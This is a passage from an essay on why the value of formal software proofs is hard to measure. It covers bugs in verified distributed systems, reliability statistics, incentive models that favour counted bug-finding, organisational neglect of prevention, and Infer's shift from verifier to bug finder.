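According to Dodds, about three months later the client tends to find a horrible bug and call Galois in anger. The proof may not have covered that part of the program, the specification may have allowed the behaviour, or the client may have changed something that the proof assumed. The theorem is still true in all these cases, but the explanation sounds like quibbling to the client. Nobody calls about the bugs that the theorem excluded, so after delivery the client is likely to think about the proof only when something outside it fails.

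### Where the bugs were in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such failures in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several machines, which must keep their data consistent even when one of them crashes or the network loses a message. The team found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and testing the programs with faulty networks and disks.

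| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and operating system | 11 | A server erases its old saved data before it has safely written the new data, so a crash in between loses both |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification permits a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooks a crash in the prover and reports that the program passed |
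| Protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate | 0 | |

These were serious bugs. Nine of the eleven in the shim layer made servers crash or hang. If the prover crashed, the build tool accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

The gap in IronFleet's specification did no immediate harm, because the server discarded repeated requests anyway. But when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to disable this, the program still passed verification, so a customer who assumed the proof covered repeated requests would have had no warning. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because the property they had proved, as they understood it, did not require the server to discard repeated requests.

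One shim-layer bug occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. If a machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of stack, a limited area of working memory, and the server crashed. The proof did not cover how much memory the function needed. So the bugs were not all strictly in unproved code, but none of them contradicted a property that the developers had proved about their protocols.

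Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the systems with proofs, though they spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for them. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere in the same systems, so their methods evidently worked. This makes the result stronger evidence than an empty search often provides. A year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs yielded 555 bugs, including 12 in protocols, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unproved systems had far more features and users. Still, the 12 protocol bugs show that experienced developers do make mistakes in protocols, which makes it more likely that the proofs prevented some.

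The paper's abstract mentions the 16 bugs but not the absence of protocol bugs. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, announced the study to a mailing list on system safety by quoting only that part of the abstract. The next day Faria (2017) replied in the thread that the quotation might be a bit misleading and added that the study had found no protocol bugs. The list's readers got both results only because one of them had read past the abstract and replied.

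### The benefit as a counterfactual

To value a proof, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Let r be the baseline rate, the number of serious failures per year that the component would suffer without the proof. Let c be the share of those failures that the theorem rules out, and L the average loss per failure. Then

expected benefit per year = r × c × L.

Suppose a component would fail once every two years without a proof, each failure costs $1 million, and the theorem covers 80% of the failures. The proof is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × $1 million = $400,000 a year.

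After the proof, the company observes only the failures that remain, which occur at a rate of r × (1 − c). In the example this is 0.1 a year, or one failure per decade. But very different proofs can lead to the same rate:

| Baseline rate (r) | Share covered (c) | Failures per year after the proof | Benefit per year at $1 million per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.1 | $0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.1 | $400,000 |
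| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | $9.9 million |

Even if the company knew the exact remaining rate, it could not tell whether its purchase was worth nothing or almost $10 million a year.

None of the quantities in the formula appears in the company's records after the proof. The baseline rate is for a version of the product that nobody runs any more. To measure the share covered, somebody would have to sort failures that did not happen into those the theorem excluded and those it would have let through. A list of caveats helps with this, but it does not show how often each caveat applies. For example, the AES-GCM proofs cover only whole blocks, and how much that matters depends on how often applications encrypt anything else. The company would also have to estimate the loss per failure for accidents that did not happen.

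A company can estimate these numbers from the component's earlier history or from similar components without proofs, as a later section describes, but a sceptical manager can dispute every such estimate. The value of fixing a bug also depends on a counterfactual, as Rescorla's argument about rediscovery showed, but everyone can at least look at the bug. This may be one reason why *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) still found considerable disagreement about whether building systems with machine-checked proofs is practical.

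### What a quiet year is worth

If the company waits and the verified component runs for a year without a serious failure, that is usually only weak evidence that the proof worked.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* explains why one can treat software failures as random. Butler and Finelli wrote the paper at NASA's Langley Research Center in 1993. Software does not wear out, and a fault is there from the first day, but the inputs that trigger it arrive unpredictably. If a program receives K inputs per year and each has a small probability p of causing a failure, the chance that it runs for t years without failing is (1 − p)<sup>Kt</sup>. This is very close to e<sup>−rt</sup>, where r = Kp is the failure rate.

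With r = 0.5, an unverified component has a 61% chance of getting through a year without a failure. For that chance to fall to 5%, it must run for about six years. Rarer failures take much longer to rule out:

| Failures per year without the proof | Chance of a quiet year anyway | Years until that chance falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0006% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 30 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 300 |

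Suppose a manager considers it equally likely that a proof has removed all serious failures and that it has removed none. If the baseline rate is 0.5, a quiet year should raise her confidence in the proof from 50% to 62%, and six quiet years should raise it to 95%. If the baseline rate is 0.01, a quiet year should raise it to only 50.25%. She also has to know the baseline rate to make either calculation.

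Few programs stay unchanged for six years, and a change can introduce a fault. After a change, some of the earlier quiet period no longer counts as evidence about the program customers run.

The formula also assumes that failures are accidental and that somebody notices them. An attacker searches for dangerous inputs deliberately and may exploit a vulnerability in secret for a long time. For a security component such as LibCrypto, a record with no reported failures could therefore mean that there was nothing to exploit, that nobody tried, or that somebody succeeded without being caught.

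### Failure rates too low to observe

The problem becomes extreme in systems on which lives depend. Butler and Finelli consider a requirement of the kind used for such systems, a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> for a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one expected failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. They also note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

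They considered whether engineers could get around this by extrapolating from the debugging process. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take an expected 340,000 years.

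Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But programmers may make similar mistakes or find the same inputs difficult. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they saw far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. Suppose the three versions really fail together once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than the calculation suggests. Butler and Finelli point out that a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. By the formula above, the chance of seeing none is about 92%.

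Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If she has essentially no prior opinion about the failure rate and has seen t<sub>0</sub> hours of failure-free operation, the probability of at least t more hours without failure is

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t).

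Setting t equal to t<sub>0</sub> gives a probability of one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the next failure will come within another 1,000 hours. By the same rule, an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires first observing a billion.

An observer with a prior opinion can be more confident, but almost all of the additional confidence comes from the opinion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing and concludes that it has a 50% chance of running for a million. Under one set of assumptions that leads to this conclusion, she must have put the chance at 45.8% before the test began, so the test added only 4.2 percentage points.

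A proof might justify such a strong opinion in advance, but Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about relying on one. They noted that people and proof tools make mistakes, and that if a proof turns out to be wrong, one learns nothing about whether the actual failure rate is high or low. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem. Their more fundamental objection was that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which the real product or environment may not match. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in shim layers are examples of this, because the proved code relied on assumptions about networks and disks that the shim layers did not satisfy.

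In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that practices such as proof provide evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that a program has no faults of the relevant kind, and do not directly support a claim that its failure rate is below some small number. This probability can still be very useful. If a manager is justifiably 99% confident that a program has no faults of the kind a proof covers, the chance of a failure from such a fault is at most 1%, however long the program runs. No affordable amount of testing could support that claim for a product with a long life.

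The 99% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. A formula in their earlier paper indicates how much data one would need. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and one starts with no opinion about it, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Counting the protocols of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar as three successes gives 80%. Reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row. This is a crude way to judge a proof, since it ignores any reason to trust the mathematics, but it suggests that the track record alone can establish little.

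Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that fast, cheap computers have eased some of these limits by making it feasible to simulate far more testing than in 1993, though this shifts some of the doubt to whether the simulation is realistic and detects every wrong answer. They also deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. The basic problem remains. In slides for a June 2025 workshop, Strigini (2025) recalled that Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus's sales talk had turned a required failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight into a claimed fact. According to Strigini, a formal argument about probability can show that such a claim is outlandish. A similar claim might still be proved right, but usually only if its makers scale it back and find the evidence the argument shows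 they need.

### Where proof is worth most

The benefit of a proof depends on the baseline failure rate multiplied by the loss per failure, but the evidence from a period without failures depends on the rate and not the loss. A component that fails every month at a cost of $10,000 and one that fails once a century at a cost of $12 million each cause an expected loss of $120,000 a year, so a proof that prevented all the failures would be worth the same for both. Three months without a failure would persuade most people that something had changed in the first component, but the same degree of evidence for the second would take 300 years.

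Proof also tends to have less to add for the first component. A fault that causes a failure every month will soon attract attention, and ordinary testing can often find it at lower cost. The faults left for a proof are mostly those that testing and use have not revealed. Before Galois began work on LibCrypto, for example, others had analysed and audited its code for years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault has a 0.2% chance of appearing within a decade on one machine but will appear about once a year across 5,000 machines, so rare faults can still matter a great deal in a widely used product. However, wide use also gives the maker more evidence, provided that customers report what they see.

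Proof is therefore likely to be most useful where failures are rare and severe, because operating records are least informative there. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that life-critical uses such as civil air transport demand rigorous mathematical validation, and that this is feasible only if engineers design the system to allow it. This is reasonable, but experience cannot confirm it directly. Butler and Finelli concede that experiments can compare formal verification with fault tolerance only for systems of low or moderate reliability. For the most critical systems, the choice between them must depend on extrapolation or other arguments.

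The lack of evidence also hides bad proofs. If a supplier leaves the most dangerous case out of a specification, and that case arises once a century, the product has a 90% chance of running for ten years without revealing the omission. During that time, its record will look the same as that of a product with a correct specification.

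## Why budgets follow measured work

A company that cannot count what a proof has prevented must still divide its engineers' time between proof and finding bugs. If it rewards what it can count, the engineers have a reason to spend more time on bugs, even when proof would be worth more. Economists have worked out how large such a reward should be. Management researchers have described a slower process, in which organisations neglect prevention without anyone choosing to. Neither group was studying verification tools, so their results show only what can happen to such tools.

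### One reward for two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined what an employer should do if it wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may drill the basic skills in the test and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Critics of such schemes wanted to pay teachers a fixed salary instead, and Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to pay.

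Suppose an engineer puts effort t<sub>1</sub> into finding bugs, which her employer can measure, and t<sub>2</sub> into proof, which it cannot. The employer observes t<sub>1</sub> plus a random error with variance s<sup>2</sup>, since the number of bugs she finds depends partly on luck. It pays her a fixed wage plus a bonus of b for each unit it observes.

B is the value of her work to the employer and C is the cost of her effort to her, both measured in money. Subscripts stand for rates of change, with 1 for bugs and 2 for proof. B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> are the extra value from a little more effort on each task, and C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> are the extra cost. C<sub>11</sub> and C<sub>22</sub> measure how quickly the extra cost of each task rises as she does more of it. C<sub>12</sub> measures how quickly the extra cost of one task rises as she does more of the other, and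 it is positive if the tasks compete for her time and attention.

The engineer also dislikes having her pay depend on luck. This costs her ½ × r × s<sup>2</sup> × b<sup>2</sup>, where r now stands for her aversion to risk. The fixed wage only moves money between the two of them, so the best bonus is the one that maximises their total surplus:

B − C − ½ × r × s<sup>2</sup> × b<sup>2</sup>.

She chooses her effort to suit herself, working on each task until the cost to her of doing a little more equals the extra pay. This means C<sub>1</sub> = b for bugs and C<sub>2</sub> = 0 for proof, which earns her nothing extra. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some work for its own sake, so she may still do some proof work.

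If the employer raises b slightly, she spends more effort on bugs. To keep C<sub>2</sub> at zero, she must cut proof by C<sub>12</sub>/C<sub>22</sub> for each unit of effort she adds to bugs. Each added unit therefore gives the employer B<sub>1</sub>, loses it B<sub>2</sub>C<sub>12</sub>/C<sub>22</sub>, and costs her b. Because C<sub>1</sub> has to rise as fast as b, she adds 1/(C<sub>11</sub> − C<sub>12</sub><sup>2</sup>/C<sub>22</sub>) units for each unit of bonus. Meanwhile the cost of risk rises by r × s<sup>2</sup> × b. At the best bonus the net gain from her effort equals the added cost of risk:

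(B<sub>1</sub> − B<sub>2</sub>C<sub>12</sub>/C<sub>22</sub> − b) / (C<sub>11</sub> − C<sub>12</sub><sup>2</sup>/C<sub>22</sub>) = r × s<sup>2</sup> × b.

Solving for b gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

b = (B<sub>1</sub> − B<sub>2</sub>C<sub>12</sub>/C<sub>22</sub>) / (1 + r × s<sup>2</sup> × (C<sub>11</sub> − C<sub>12</sub><sup>2</sup>/C<sub>22</sub>)).

Their more general rule, which covers any number of tasks, gives the same result when the error in measuring the second task is infinite. The formula holds as long as she does some of both tasks.

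The best bonus is smaller when luck matters more or the engineer is more averse to risk, because both increase the denominator. The numerator is the value of a little more bug finding minus the value of the proof work it displaces. More accurate bug counts reduce s<sup>2</sup> but don't change the numerator, so if the numerator is zero, the best bonus is zero even when the company counts bugs perfectly.

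### An invented example

Let a be the engineer's effort on bug finding and p her effort on proof. Their value to the company is a + 2p, so a unit of proof is worth twice as much as a unit of bug finding. Her cost is

(a<sup>2</sup> + p<sup>2</sup>)/2 + ap/2 − a − p.

The last two terms represent her enjoyment of the work, which can make the total cost negative. To keep the example simple, suppose she does not mind risk.

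Without a bonus, she chooses a and p so that a + p/2 = 1 and p + a/2 = 1, which gives a = p = 2/3. With a bonus of 1 per unit of bug finding, the first equation becomes a + p/2 = 2 and the second stays the same, which gives a = 2 and p = 0.

| Bonus | Bug finding (a) | Proof (p) | Value to the company | Cost to the engineer | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | −0.67 | 2.67 |
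| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The bonus triples bug finding but adds nothing to the value of her work, because each extra unit of bug finding displaces half a unit of proof, and the two are worth the same. Only her cost rises, and the company has to cover it through her pay. The formula also shows that the best bonus on bug counts is zero. With B<sub>1</sub> = 1, B<sub>2</sub> = 2, C<sub>12</sub> = ½ and C<sub>22</sub> = 1, the numerator is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0.

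A company might still choose a bonus of 1 if it believes that proof is worthless, because setting B<sub>2</sub> to zero in the formula gives b = 1. The company's estimate of the surplus, which leaves out the value of proof, then rises from 1.33 to 2.00. It also records three times as much bug finding, so the policy appears to have worked. The true surplus has fallen from 2.67 to 2.00, but the lost proofs don't show up in the company's records, which never included proofs.

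Dropping the bonus avoids this loss but doesn't encourage the engineer to do more proof. If the company could measure both tasks and pay their full value (1 for bug finding and 2 for proof), the engineer would do 0.67 units of bug finding and 2.67 of proof, producing a surplus of 4.67. In this example, being able to measure proof is worth much more than choosing the right bonus for bugs.

The formula gives exactly zero because of the numbers chosen. If a unit of proof were worth the same as a unit of bug finding, the best bonus would be 0.5. If it were worth three times as much, the formula would give −0.5, a charge for every bug found. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a negative bonus fails when a worker can freely lower her measured output. Here, the engineer could stop reporting bugs, so the best bonus would still be zero.

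The two tasks might also help each other. An engineer who has written a precise specification may find it easier to see where the program goes wrong, and a tool such as CBMC can be used for both tasks. If C<sub>12</sub> were −½ instead of ½, the best bonus on bugs would be 2, and it would also increase proof work. The argument against rewarding bug counts therefore depends on how much the two tasks compete for the same people's time. It is much weaker where different people do them or where one leads to the other.

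### From bonuses to budgets

Few companies pay engineers by the bug, but promotion, praise or a larger budget next year can have the same effect as a bonus. The model can apply one level up, to a manager who divides a budget between bug finders and verifiers while the company judges him by bug counts. The Coverity customer who was furious when an upgrade tripled his open errors was in roughly this position, though he was rewarded for lowering the count. Some rewards, such as the reputation a researcher gains through CVEs, come from outside the company, and an employer cannot easily prevent them.

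The model describes what a well-informed employer should do, which is often to reward counts weakly or not at all, so it does not imply that employers will reward them too heavily. Holmstrom and Milgrom use it to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage, and they cite cases where employers seem to have understood the problem. For example, home remodelling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, though delays are common and disruptive. A builder with such a reward might neglect details that the owner can't easily specify. Contracts for commercial buildings often do include one, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial buyers can better set and check quality standards. Another possible reason they mention is that homeowners often change the design during the work, which would make a deadline meaningless.

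Similarly, fast-food franchisees pay the chain at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the company bears any loss in the long-term value of a restaurant it owns, so it avoids rewarding managers for raising current sales in ways that reduce that value. These cases fit the model, but they may also have other explanations.

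Bug counts distort a budget, then, only if something prevents the company from responding sensibly. The company may underestimate the value of proof, as in the example, or it may not control the rewards. It is quite likely to underestimate proof when even specialists disagree about how much a proof has prevented.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can gain by giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker rewards. A software company could reward a bug-finding team for its results and pay a separate verification team fixed salaries. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates how freely employers can split tasks. The company would also still have to divide its budget between the two teams, and whoever did so might have results only from the bug-finding team.

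### How organisations come to neglect prevention

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) examine why methods that demonstrably improve quality so often fail in practice. They describe how prevention can lose out even if nobody offers a reward for neglecting it. For over a dozen case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors, chemicals and telecommunications, they interviewed participants and examined company records.

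An organisation's output depends on how many hours people work and on its capability, meaning how much they produce per hour. Training, maintenance and removing the causes of defects build capability, which otherwise decays as machines wear out and procedures become outdated. When output falls short of a target, managers can press people to work harder or give them time to improve the process. Working harder raises output at once, but only while the extra effort lasts. Improving the process has a more lasting effect, but it takes from a few months for a simple machine to several years for something as complex as product development.

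People under pressure first give up breaks and work overtime. When they run out of hours, they take shortcuts, such as skipping maintenance, training or documentation. Output rises again, because the time they save goes into production and capability doesn't fall right away. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a software engineer who skips documentation to finish a project on time. The effect shows up only weeks or months later, when she has to go back and fix bugs.

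Capability then declines, and output falls below the target again. Managers apply more pressure, people spend even less time on improvement, and capability declines further. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The loop can run in reverse if improvement raises output and gives people more time for further improvement, but in most of the organisations Repenning and Sterman studied, it reduced capability.

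Managers in the trap tend to blame their staff. Suppose they need six more hours of productive work per person each week. Under pressure, people find two hours by cutting breaks and web surfing, and take the other four from training and improvement. Managers see output rise by six hours' worth and conclude that their staff had been slacking, though only two of those hours came from extra effort. When output drops months later, they are more likely to blame the staff again than to suspect the pressure they applied.

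Staff also have reasons to hide the problem. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped someone else's defects would come to light first.

Over time, this also affects who runs the organisation. A company that depends on last-minute rescues promotes the people who carry them out. They then favour others like themselves, so senior management fills up with people who were promoted for handling crises. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had reached his position this way. The title of their article, "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened," came from an engineer at a car company.

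The same process could occur in a software company that uses a verifier. As a release approaches, the team stops updating its specification and proofs so it can fix reported bugs. The product ships on time, but later code changes make the old proofs obsolete. More bugs then reach customers, and fixing them leaves less time to repair the proofs. The company notices an engineer who stays up all night to fix a failure, but not one whose proof would have prevented it, because then there would have been no failure to see.

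Holmstrom and Milgrom assume an employer who knows what the neglected task is worth and chooses a suitable reward. Repenning and Sterman instead describe managers who misjudge its value because the benefits of a shortcut arrive before its costs, and who become more confident in that misjudgment with each round of experience. These managers may sincerely want prevention and still give it too little time.

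Repenning and Sterman report seeing these dynamics in almost every organisation they studied. The process is therefore probably not rare, but case studies like these can't establish how common it is elsewhere or how much of a company's neglect of prevention it explains. Repenning and Sterman's simulation shows that their model's assumptions are enough to produce the pattern of early gains and later decline, but not that those assumptions describe any particular company.

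### Voters and disaster preparedness

Election results can be used to estimate how much credit prevention receives. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county results from US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They distinguished relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for nationwide changes from one election to the next.

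Voters rewarded the incumbent party for disaster relief spending. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the party's share of the county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had a slightly negative estimated effect on votes that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This was true even though preparedness reduced damage. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million or so in spending saved about $49 million, or about $7 per dollar, in a single cycle. Counting later cycles too, and adjusting for interest and the gradual decay of the projects, they estimated a saving of about $15 per dollar. This is an average, and they acknowledge that the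 next project might save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

Healy and Malhotra could estimate what preparedness prevented because they had records of disasters in thousands of counties over two decades. A company with one verified component has no comparable records. Healy and Malhotra's estimate didn't help politicians at the time, though, because voters had not seen it and gave them no credit for the damage avoided.

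The study is a weaker test of visibility than it first appears. Healy and Malhotra discuss the possibility that voters don't reward preparedness because they cannot see how bad a disaster would have been without it. But when the researchers separated relief by type, they found that voters rewarded only payments made directly to individuals. Relief that benefited a whole community, such as grants for clearing debris, earned no detectable votes, though people can see cleared streets. Voters may simply like receiving money. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to establish whether voters would have rewarded preparedness spending in that form.

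Healy and Malhotra also found no sign that voters responded to the largest preparedness projects, which should have been easier to notice, though they had no data on news coverage. Some of their other examples suggest that visibility matters. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government invested heavily in airport security, a form of prevention that every passenger sees. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave preparedness grants directly to local communities and involved businesses and local leaders in the work. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats' share of the vote moved 1.9% further in their favour in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

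More recent work disputes the view that voters are short-sighted. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Politics*, reports strong support for prevention in surveys, even when respondents have to trade it against relief, higher taxes or cuts to other programmes. Surveys draw people's attention to prevention, which election campaigns may not do, so the survey results alone would not contradict Healy and Malhotra. But the study also finds election results that suggest voters act on these preferences. If the study is right, people will reward prevention in at least some circumstances.

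### Managers who value prevention without a count

A manager who understands this can still decide to pay for prevention. Holmstrom and Milgrom's well-informed employer makes a similar choice when it refuses to reward bug counts. Repenning and Sterman describe two companies where informed managers went further and invested in prevention before it had produced results.

In 1991, the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team led by Winston Ledet, a manager, built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a game. Players who skipped planned maintenance kept costs low until their equipment began to fail. Those who invested in it saw costs rise and production fall before both improved. The game let people experience in a few hours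 what would take months or longer in a real plant. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992.

Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. The plants that adopted it may have had better managers to begin with, so the programme may not have caused the whole difference.

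BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had seen the same thing happen in the game and persisted. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years. According to Repenning and Sterman, they had not acted only because they believed they had no time or resources for improvement and could not make a difference.

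These cases show that managers can support prevention while the figures are unfavorable, but they are less encouraging for proof than they seem. The refinery had hundreds of pump failures a year, so its managers could expect clear evidence fairly soon, and the count then supported their judgment. A manager who pays for a proof against a failure that would occur once a century, and her successor after her, must keep defending it without such evidence.

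Du Pont's success did not fully protect the programme either. A member of the modelling team predicted that once the problems declined, the company would take people off the work and the problems would return. Company-wide cost cuts did lead to large staff reductions, which limited the programme's expansion. Ledet took early retirement and began working with other companies on the game.

Knowing that prevention is underfunded may not be enough to fix the problem, even in principle. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) analyse a mathematical model in which fully rational voters know that politicians spend too little on preventing disasters but still re-elect them at very high rates. The model assumes that politicians know their own motives but voters can't be sure what those motives are. A manager might face a similar difficulty when an engineer asks for a year to complete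 a proof, because she may not be able to tell whether the product needs it or the engineer just enjoys proofs. She can check bug reports, so it can be sensible for her to prefer them.

A company may also prefer a bug finder for reasons unrelated to measurement. Verifiers can be expensive and hard to use, and many products do not need the assurance they provide. Such a company would favour bug finding in its budget even if managers could see every failure that a proof had prevented. Finding out how much the measurement asymmetry contributed requires looking at the history of particular tools and at the reasons practitioners give in interviews for adopting or rejecting them.

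## How tools built for proof came to be sold as bug finders

Infer, one of the two analyzers that Facebook ran on its code, began as a verifier. Its developers presented it in 2011 as an automatic tool for proving that C programs are memory safe, which means roughly that they never use memory they have no right to access. By 2019, Facebook credited it with finding more than 100,000 issues that developers had fixed. The core of the analysis still stayed faithful to the original research, according to a document titled *Infer* that Imperial College London submitted to Britain's national assessment of research.

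### What Infer set out to prove

C programs use pointers to refer to places in memory. Two pointers can refer to the same place, so a change made through one may alter data that a distant part of the program relies on. In 2001, researchers proposed separation logic for reasoning about such programs, at first with pencil and paper. Smallfoot, an automated tool from 2005, still required users to write preconditions, which state what must hold before a function runs, for every function. Bi-abduction, a technique published in 2009, let a tool work out the preconditions automatically.

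Peter O'Hearn, one of its inventors, gives a small example in *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* (2023). A function p receives a pointer y from its caller and creates two one-item lists, x and z. It then calls foo(x, y) and foo(x, z), and returns x. The function foo needs two separate lists and leaves a list at x.

When the tool reaches the first call, it knows about x and z but not about y. It has to solve

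H ∗ A ⊢ H′ ∗ F.

H is the known memory, H′ is the memory the call needs, ∗ joins separate regions of memory, and ⊢ means the left side implies the right. The tool must find A, the missing memory, and F, the memory left over. Here A is "y points to a list" and F is the list at z. The tool adds A to the precondition of p and keeps F for later. The second call needs lists at x and z, and both are available. This proves that if y points to a list, p runs without a memory error and returns a list. The tool can use this theorem wherever another function calls p, without analysing p again.

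Infer extracts its bug reports from failed proofs. In OpenSSL, for example, it found that a function for handling dates can return a null pointer, which doesn't point to any object. Another function used the result without checking it, so the proof failed and Infer reported the line, with a 61-step explanation of the failure. Infer's team reported 15 bugs to OpenSSL, including this one, and the project fixed them all.

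Cristiano Calcagno of Imperial and Dino Distefano of Queen Mary University of London founded Monoidics in January 2009 to sell the tool. Queen Mary's *The Infer tool for automatic verification of memory violations in software systems* describes the product as an automatic program verification tool and names Airbus, Mitsubishi, Toyota and the chip designer ARM among its customers. Several of these companies make products in which a software failure can kill people, so they had reason to want proof. Facebook bought Monoidics' assets in July 2013 and hired its engineers.

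### What Facebook's developers saw

The team still called its work verification two years later. In *Moving Fast with Software Verification*, Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues explain that Infer was sound relative to a mathematical model of the program. The model left out concurrency and some of the ways phone apps choose which function to call, so they warned that Infer could still miss bugs. They saw soundness partly as a way to understand the analysis's limits. Infer was also weak on arithmetic and array bounds at the time, so it was poorly suited to finding the fault in `before`.

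At Facebook, the team concentrated first on null pointers and on leaks, where a program fails to give back memory or other resources. Many of the Android failures in the company's records came from these errors. They were also harder to fix than errors on the website, which Facebook could correct the same day, because a repaired app helped only users who installed the update. Calcagno and colleagues add that the team started with a few kinds of error because programmers had to learn to trust the tool.

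Every night, Infer analysed the whole codebase, which could take more than four hours, and stored the preconditions and postconditions it inferred. It used these to check each proposed change within about ten minutes. Infer was still attempting proofs, but its code review comments reported only the ones that failed.

The public case for Infer came to rely on counts of these failures. Queen Mary University of London reported that Facebook's developers fixed more than 25,000 bugs reported by Infer in the second half of 2017 alone. Imperial College London described Facebook's 100,000 issues as bugs and called them a direct result of the basic research. But by 2019, Infer had over 30 types of report, and some came from simple style rules that need no separation logic, so the total does not show how many fixes depended on the research.

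Both universities also cite a result from Uber that comes closer to measuring prevention. After Uber adopted Infer alongside a tool of its own, null-pointer failures in its live apps fell by a factor of ten. This figure reflects failures that customers no longer experienced, but it does not separate Infer's contribution from the other tool's.

Outsiders now tend to classify Infer as a practical bug finder. *The Static Analyzer Infer in SV-COMP* (2022), written when researchers entered it in an academic competition for verifiers, explains that Infer, unlike most of its competitors, "is not an academic verifier". Infer is still free and open source in 2026. AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, describes it as a static analyzer from Meta, Facebook's parent company, that detects null pointers, leaks and data races.

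### RacerD gives up a proof

The change of purpose is easier to follow in RacerD, the part of Infer that looks for data races. A data race occurs when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same memory, at least one writes to it, and nothing makes them take turns. Programmers usually make threads take turns with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time.

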